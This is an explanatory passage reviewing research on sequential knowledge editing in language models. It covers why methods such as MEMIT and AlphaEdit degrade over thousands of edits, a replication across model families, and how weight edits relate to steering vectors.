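Inserting 10,000 facts in one batch changes the weights once, but inserting them one at a time changes the weights 10,000 times. Fang and colleagues used batches of 100, so their 2,000 edits took 20 updates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both broke down after about 2,000 edits, while a single batch of 10,000 still worked. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found a similar decline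 in GPT-J, which forgot about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

Liu and colleagues derived a one-at-a-time update that gives the same weights as a batch. In its simplest form it is

W_new = W + [e − (W − W₀)k] kᵀA⁻¹

W₀ is the original matrix, e is the gap measured in the original model, and A adds the keys of all edits so far to C₀. The term (W − W₀)k is what earlier edits have already added to the output for this key, and the update subtracts it. The researchers proved that this keeps the total change in the weights below a fixed limit. If the method ignores earlier edits, the limit grows in proportion to their number t. If it protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, but omits the subtraction, the limit grows as 1 + log t.

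Logarithmic growth alone cannot explain a collapse, since 1 + log t rises only from 8.6 at 2,000 edits to 10.2 at 10,000. The proof assumes that keys and gaps stay below a fixed size, but Liu and colleagues point out that both can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse. Larger weights would then lead to larger edits, which could explain why the failure is so sudden.

With the new update, Qwen3 8B gave the inserted answer for 98.8% of facts after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, but it gave the new answer to reworded questions only about half the time. The method was much better at preserving general ability than at limiting an edit to the intended fact. MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, while the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The proof applies only when edits to different layers are independent, which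 they are not in standard MEMIT.

Other researchers attribute the damage to particular directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that repeated edits disrupt the directions that the original weight matrices amplify most. Protecting those directions helped preserve general abilities through up to 20,000 edits. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, instead emphasise directions in which activations hardly vary, where even a small edit can exceed the normal signal. They do not assume that these directions carry meaning, so a large relative change there may be harmless. The first explanation has better support because Zhang and colleagues tested it by protecting the directions they blamed.

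Edits to the same subject can also interfere with each other. ROME's key comes from the subject's name, so questions about where the Space Needle is and who designed it use the same key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for same-subject edits, but the method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B still fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Edits in larger models

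*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the AlphaEdit experiments and added newer models. The table shows the results after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model | New answer preferred | Neighbouring facts, before | Neighbouring facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
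| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3% | 86.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9% | 54.5% | 49.7% |

Larger Llama models did better, but the differences between model families were greater. Qwen2.5 3B lost 4 points on neighbouring facts, compared with about 20 for Llama 3 8B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that AlphaEdit fails in Gemma because Gemma normalises the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream, so the stream does not receive the value the edit was meant to insert. There is little evidence on large models, because neither AlphaEdit's experiments nor those of Liu and colleagues used models with more than 8 billion parameters.

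The replication also tested longer sequences of edits. After 5,000 edits, four models preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, but after 10,000, GPT-J's rate was back up to 97.8%. Damaged weights seem unlikely to recover through another 5,000 edits, so the figure at 5,000 may be partly an error in the evaluation, as Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge. Scores on general tests declined more gradually, with Llama 3 8B's MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Text from edited models was often incoherent even when the probability scores looked good, and the researchers could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

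Changing weights directly may not be the best way to update facts. Ren and colleagues report that retrieving the new information and giving it to the model beat every weight-editing method in all their tests. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead trained models on new facts, using stories and reasoning questions. Over five successive batches, the models forgot a little of the earlier material, but their MMLU scores did not fall.

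### Weights and activations in one equation

Steering and weight editing both change what a layer adds to the residual stream. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the output of an altered layer as

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where b is the layer's bias and m₁ and m₂ set the strength. The change in the output is m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb. A steering vector changes only b, fine-tuning can change both W and b, and LoRA usually changes only W.

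ROME also fits this equation, although Xu and colleagues do not discuss it. Its ΔW adds the vector e to the output, scaled by how closely the input matches the new key. A fact edit is like a steering vector whose strength depends on the subject. LEACE adds a multiple of δ that depends on how strongly the activation expresses the concept. Both methods use a fixed direction and a covariance matrix that helps set the amount.

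Xu and colleagues compared trained weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each prompt, they took one answer with the target concept and one with its opposite, and recorded the probabilities p₊ and p₋ at different strengths. They measured

preference = log(p₊ / p₋)

utility = log[(p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋)]

Suppose stronger steering changes p₊ from 0.3 to 0.06 and p₋ from 0.1 to 0.01. Preference rises from 1.1 to 1.8, while utility falls from −0.4 to −2.6. With all three types of intervention, preference at first changed in proportion to the strength and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction. Scaling up a change to the weights therefore also reduces capability, as strong steering does.

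This definition of utility counts only two prepared answers, so utility also falls if the model switches to a different answer that is just as good. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving their natural manifold, but they assume this instead of measuring the manifold's shape. Their curves fit the data closely, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar loss from a linear model with no manifold, so the fit does not show that curvature is responsible.
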